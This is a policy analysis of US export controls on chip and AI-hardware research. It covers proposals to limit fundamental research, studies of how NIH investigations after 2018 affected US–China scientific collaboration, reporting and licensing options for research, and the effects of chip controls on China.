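Some members of Congress want export controls to cover some open research. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a review of BIS to call for new controls on fundamental research, according to the committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS*. He also wanted the Biden administration to reform NSDD-189, the 1985 directive that protects open research. In 2023 the House Select Committee proposed requiring export licences for some research collaborations that use controlled items, according to AIP.

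The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argues that basic findings can help an army even if they are published. It wrote in *From Ph.D. to PLA* that calling research fundamental "does not make it harmless". Its best evidence comes from an earlier investigation into Defense Department grants. The committee obtained a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. According to the document, an American professor's 12-year partnership with a Chinese institution helped China develop new materials for advanced weapons.

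If the document is genuine, it is good evidence that working together for years can transfer valuable knowledge, but it is weaker evidence for controlling open research in general. The professor's published papers were available to everyone, so the partnership must have added something else, such as practical skill or early access to results. The case also concerned materials for weapons and aircraft, not chips.

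A narrower exclusion would have a limited effect as long as researchers could still publish. Suppose BIS required a licence before a California group could discuss its new transistor with colleagues in Shanghai. The group might have to keep quiet for a year or two, but the Shanghai laboratory could read the paper once it came out. To prevent that, the government would have to restrict publication, which courts would probably view with great suspicion.

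Supporters of a narrower exclusion could rightly reply that a delay is useful in a fast-moving field and that papers leave out much of the practical detail. But a ban on working with particular institutions addresses the same problem without requiring universities to seek licences for students and visitors from China. The ban's main weakness is that it doesn't cover open research done without public money, which produces perhaps 15% to 48% of the papers on new AI hardware.

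Universities oppose a broader approach partly because they think the United States would lose more than China. In a letter against Moolenaar's SAFE Research Act, AAU and APLU (2025), which represent research universities, argued that joint projects show Americans where China is ahead. They also quoted Defense Department guidance from August 2025 that the benefits of open research "greatly outweigh" the security gained by controlling it. The department's view carries some weight because it has strong reasons to protect military secrets. China publishes many chip papers, so the argument about learning from partners is more convincing for chips than for fields where it publishes little. The associations' claim that current safeguards are working is less convincing, given the Defense Department's failure to monitor its grants.

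Universities have also resisted narrower changes to the rules for foreign staff and students. COGR, an association of research institutions, has defended the exclusion and objected to a special licensing policy for sharing quantum technology with foreigners inside the United States. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Commerce Department once withdrew a proposal to base deemed-export rules on a person's country of birth instead of current citizenship.

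### What happened to American scientists after 2018

The best evidence on side effects comes from the life sciences. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 its investigations had involved at least 214 scientists, and about 90% of the cases concerned money or activities in China. Some scientists lost their funding or their jobs.

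Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, compared two groups of American life scientists:

1. The first group consisted of 35,140 scientists who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014.
2. The comparison group consisted of 78,086 scientists who had foreign co-authors in those years, but none in China up to 2018.
3. The researchers followed both groups' papers from 2015 to 2021 and measured how the gap between them changed after 2018. They adjusted for lasting differences between individuals and for changes that affected everyone in a given year.

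| Outcome | Change for scientists with Chinese co-authors, relative to the others |
|---|---|
| Life-science papers | 2.1% fewer |
| Citations to those papers | 10.1% fewer |
| Citations to their papers in other fields | 5.7% fewer |
| Citations to all their papers | 10.5% fewer |

There are good reasons to think that political pressure caused much of this decline. The two groups had followed similar trends before the investigations, and the gap had already opened in 2019, before the pandemic. It was also larger in fields with more NIH funding. The decline occurred whether or not the NIH or China had funded the research, and it was more pronounced in fields with many US–China collaborations, such as materials engineering, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*

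However, the study can't isolate the effect of funding rules. That same year, the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, so scientists may have feared prosecution more than losing a grant. Some of the drop in citations could also reflect fewer Chinese readers rather than worse research. Jia and colleagues also linked their estimates to weaker growth in whole fields, but they presented that result as suggestive because a field can slow for many reasons.

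Fear probably spread the effect well beyond the 214 people under investigation, who would have made up only 0.6% of the group with Chinese co-authors even if all of them had belonged to it. Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, several of whom said they were less willing to start projects with Chinese colleagues. Some had changed research topics as a result. They seem to have given up partners rather than federal money, much as the 30 universities did after the Defense Department's audits in 2026.

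A funding rule can therefore influence far more research than it formally covers, but officials can't choose which research it affects. A scientist who avoids all Chinese partners gives up harmless projects along with sensitive ones. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *AASF Letter on the SAFE Research Act* (2025) warned that the bill would harm Asian American researchers in particular. The NIH study gives some support to that concern, since it found a larger decline among Asian scientists.

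Political tension may also have discouraged students. *Building a Wall Around Science*, another working paper, compared groups before and after US–China relations worsened. Ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to choose the United States, according to Chemistry World's *US–China tensions appear to be damaging countries' science, analysis finds*. University chip laboratories depend on doctoral students for much of their work, so a similar fall in electrical engineering students could slow American chip research. Neither study measured chip research separately.

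### A duty to report research or get a licence for it

Congress could instead require everyone doing certain kinds of hardware research to report it to the government. A company developing a new memory chip, for example, might have to disclose the project and its partners, but it could go ahead without permission. This would cover Nvidia and privately funded university groups as well as companies with grants. It would also give officials earlier warning, because a company with no foreign staff or partners on a project may never need to ask BIS for a licence.

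It is difficult to decide what should be reported. VerWey suggests signs of an emerging technology that officials could look for, such as at least 50 papers a year for five years. EUV research first passed 50 papers in a year in 1998, so it couldn't have met that test until 2002. By then ASML had been in the American consortium for three years and had bought SVG Lithography. A looser test would have identified EUV sooner, but also many ideas that failed.

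The government could define a reporting duty by performance, as it does for controlled chips. A rule might cover any manufacturing process for transistors below a certain size, or any memory above a certain speed. This would work for improvements to existing products, but export controls already cover those if the company keeps them secret. Nobody knows which measure will matter for a new kind of device, so the duty would add the least information about new ideas, which officials also know the least about.

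Reporting would also collect companies' most valuable plans in one place, where a foreign spy or a careless official could expose them. Officials could reduce the risk by asking only for a project's subject and partners. That would probably be enough to spot a worrying collaboration, but not to judge how advanced the work was.

Requiring a licence for the research itself would go much further. Officials would have to decide whether an unproven idea was dangerous, and they might judge it as badly as the reviewer who dismissed EUV's forerunner in 1986. In their review of US policy tools, Fischer and colleagues ranked automatic secrecy, which is used for nuclear weapons research, as the least likely of ten to be used for AI. They noted that many legal experts would consider it unconstitutional. They also expected few researchers to take part in voluntary screening of papers unless the risks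 became much more serious.

A limited reporting duty is the more plausible version, but its benefit depends on what officials do with the information. If they can't stop a collaboration or offer the company an alternative, they may learn about a problem without being able to solve it.

### Controlling tools, chips and know-how

The remaining option is to focus the rules on what a rival would need to make advanced chips and leave open research alone. An EUV machine reportedly cost $350 million in 2023 and weighs about 180 tonnes, so a customs officer can find one much more easily than a university can detect an unreported conversation. ASML makes only about 15% of the machine itself and gets parts from some 5,000 suppliers, so a rival would also need to reproduce the skills of many other companies.

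Independent analysts have proposed similar changes of emphasis. The Federation of American Scientists argues that research security focuses too much on university staff and partnerships. It wants protection to depend on the risks of particular research, and the government to identify more clearly which information needs protecting. The Quincy Institute (2025) describes open science as a strategic advantage for the United States because it attracted talented researchers from around the world. Both arguments count against treating all foreign collaboration as a threat, though neither means that every project is safe to share.

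Controls on machines make advanced chips more expensive but don't stop factories from making them. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes nine steps with EUV lithography, or 34 with the previous kind. Each extra step takes time and can introduce defects. To close off this route, governments have to control some older machines too, which hurts more companies and gives them more reason to object.

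Chip companies argue that lost sales leave them less money for research. VerWey makes the same point about protecting technologies too early. The effect has been hard to see at Nvidia, the largest AI chip designer, whose R&D spending grew by 43% in the year to January 2026 despite the limits on its sales to China. The argument is more convincing for companies that depend heavily on Chinese customers and haven't grown as much as Nvidia in other markets.

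Closing gaps in current controls would also cost less than building a new system for open research. As of September 2025, Changxin Memory Technologies, the leading Chinese developer of high-bandwidth memory, wasn't on the Entity List and could buy some American chipmaking equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service. The service also found that American companies' research and joint ventures in China had supported some Chinese advances. Restricting more of that private work would directly address manufacturing know-how, which a rule on university papers would not do.

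### Did chip controls slow Chinese research or spur it?

Chinese chip research has grown since the United States tightened its controls, but that doesn't mean the controls caused the growth. China issued a national plan in 2014 to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030. That was four years before Washington began tightening controls and eight years before its first broad limits on AI chips. China had also started its largest chip investment fund by then. Some of the growth would surely have happened without the controls.

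Chinese successes after 2022 are also poor evidence that the controls failed, because Chinese companies could still get a lot of American technology. Nvidia responded to the first limits by designing the H800 for China, and DeepSeek used it for its AI language model. Other companies could build up stocks before new rules took effect. In May 2025 BIS concluded that Huawei had developed its Ascend AI chips in violation of US controls. Chinese progress could therefore reflect loopholes and evasion as much as Chinese inventions.

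China's behaviour is mixed evidence of how much the chip controls hurt it. It has reportedly pressed Washington to relax controls on high-bandwidth memory, which suggests that the shortage hurts. But it also raised security concerns about the H20 after the United States approved it, and effectively blocked another chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. If China had only wanted more computing power, it would have welcomed both chips. It may have wanted to protect its own chipmakers, or to bargain for better American chips.

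The controls probably made advanced chips somewhat harder to get and gave Chinese companies a somewhat stronger reason to buy from domestic suppliers. To measure either effect, researchers would need to know how quickly Chinese chipmakers would have advanced without the controls. The companies' published papers are a poor guide, because Chinese chipmakers have the same reasons as American ones to keep their manufacturing processes secret.
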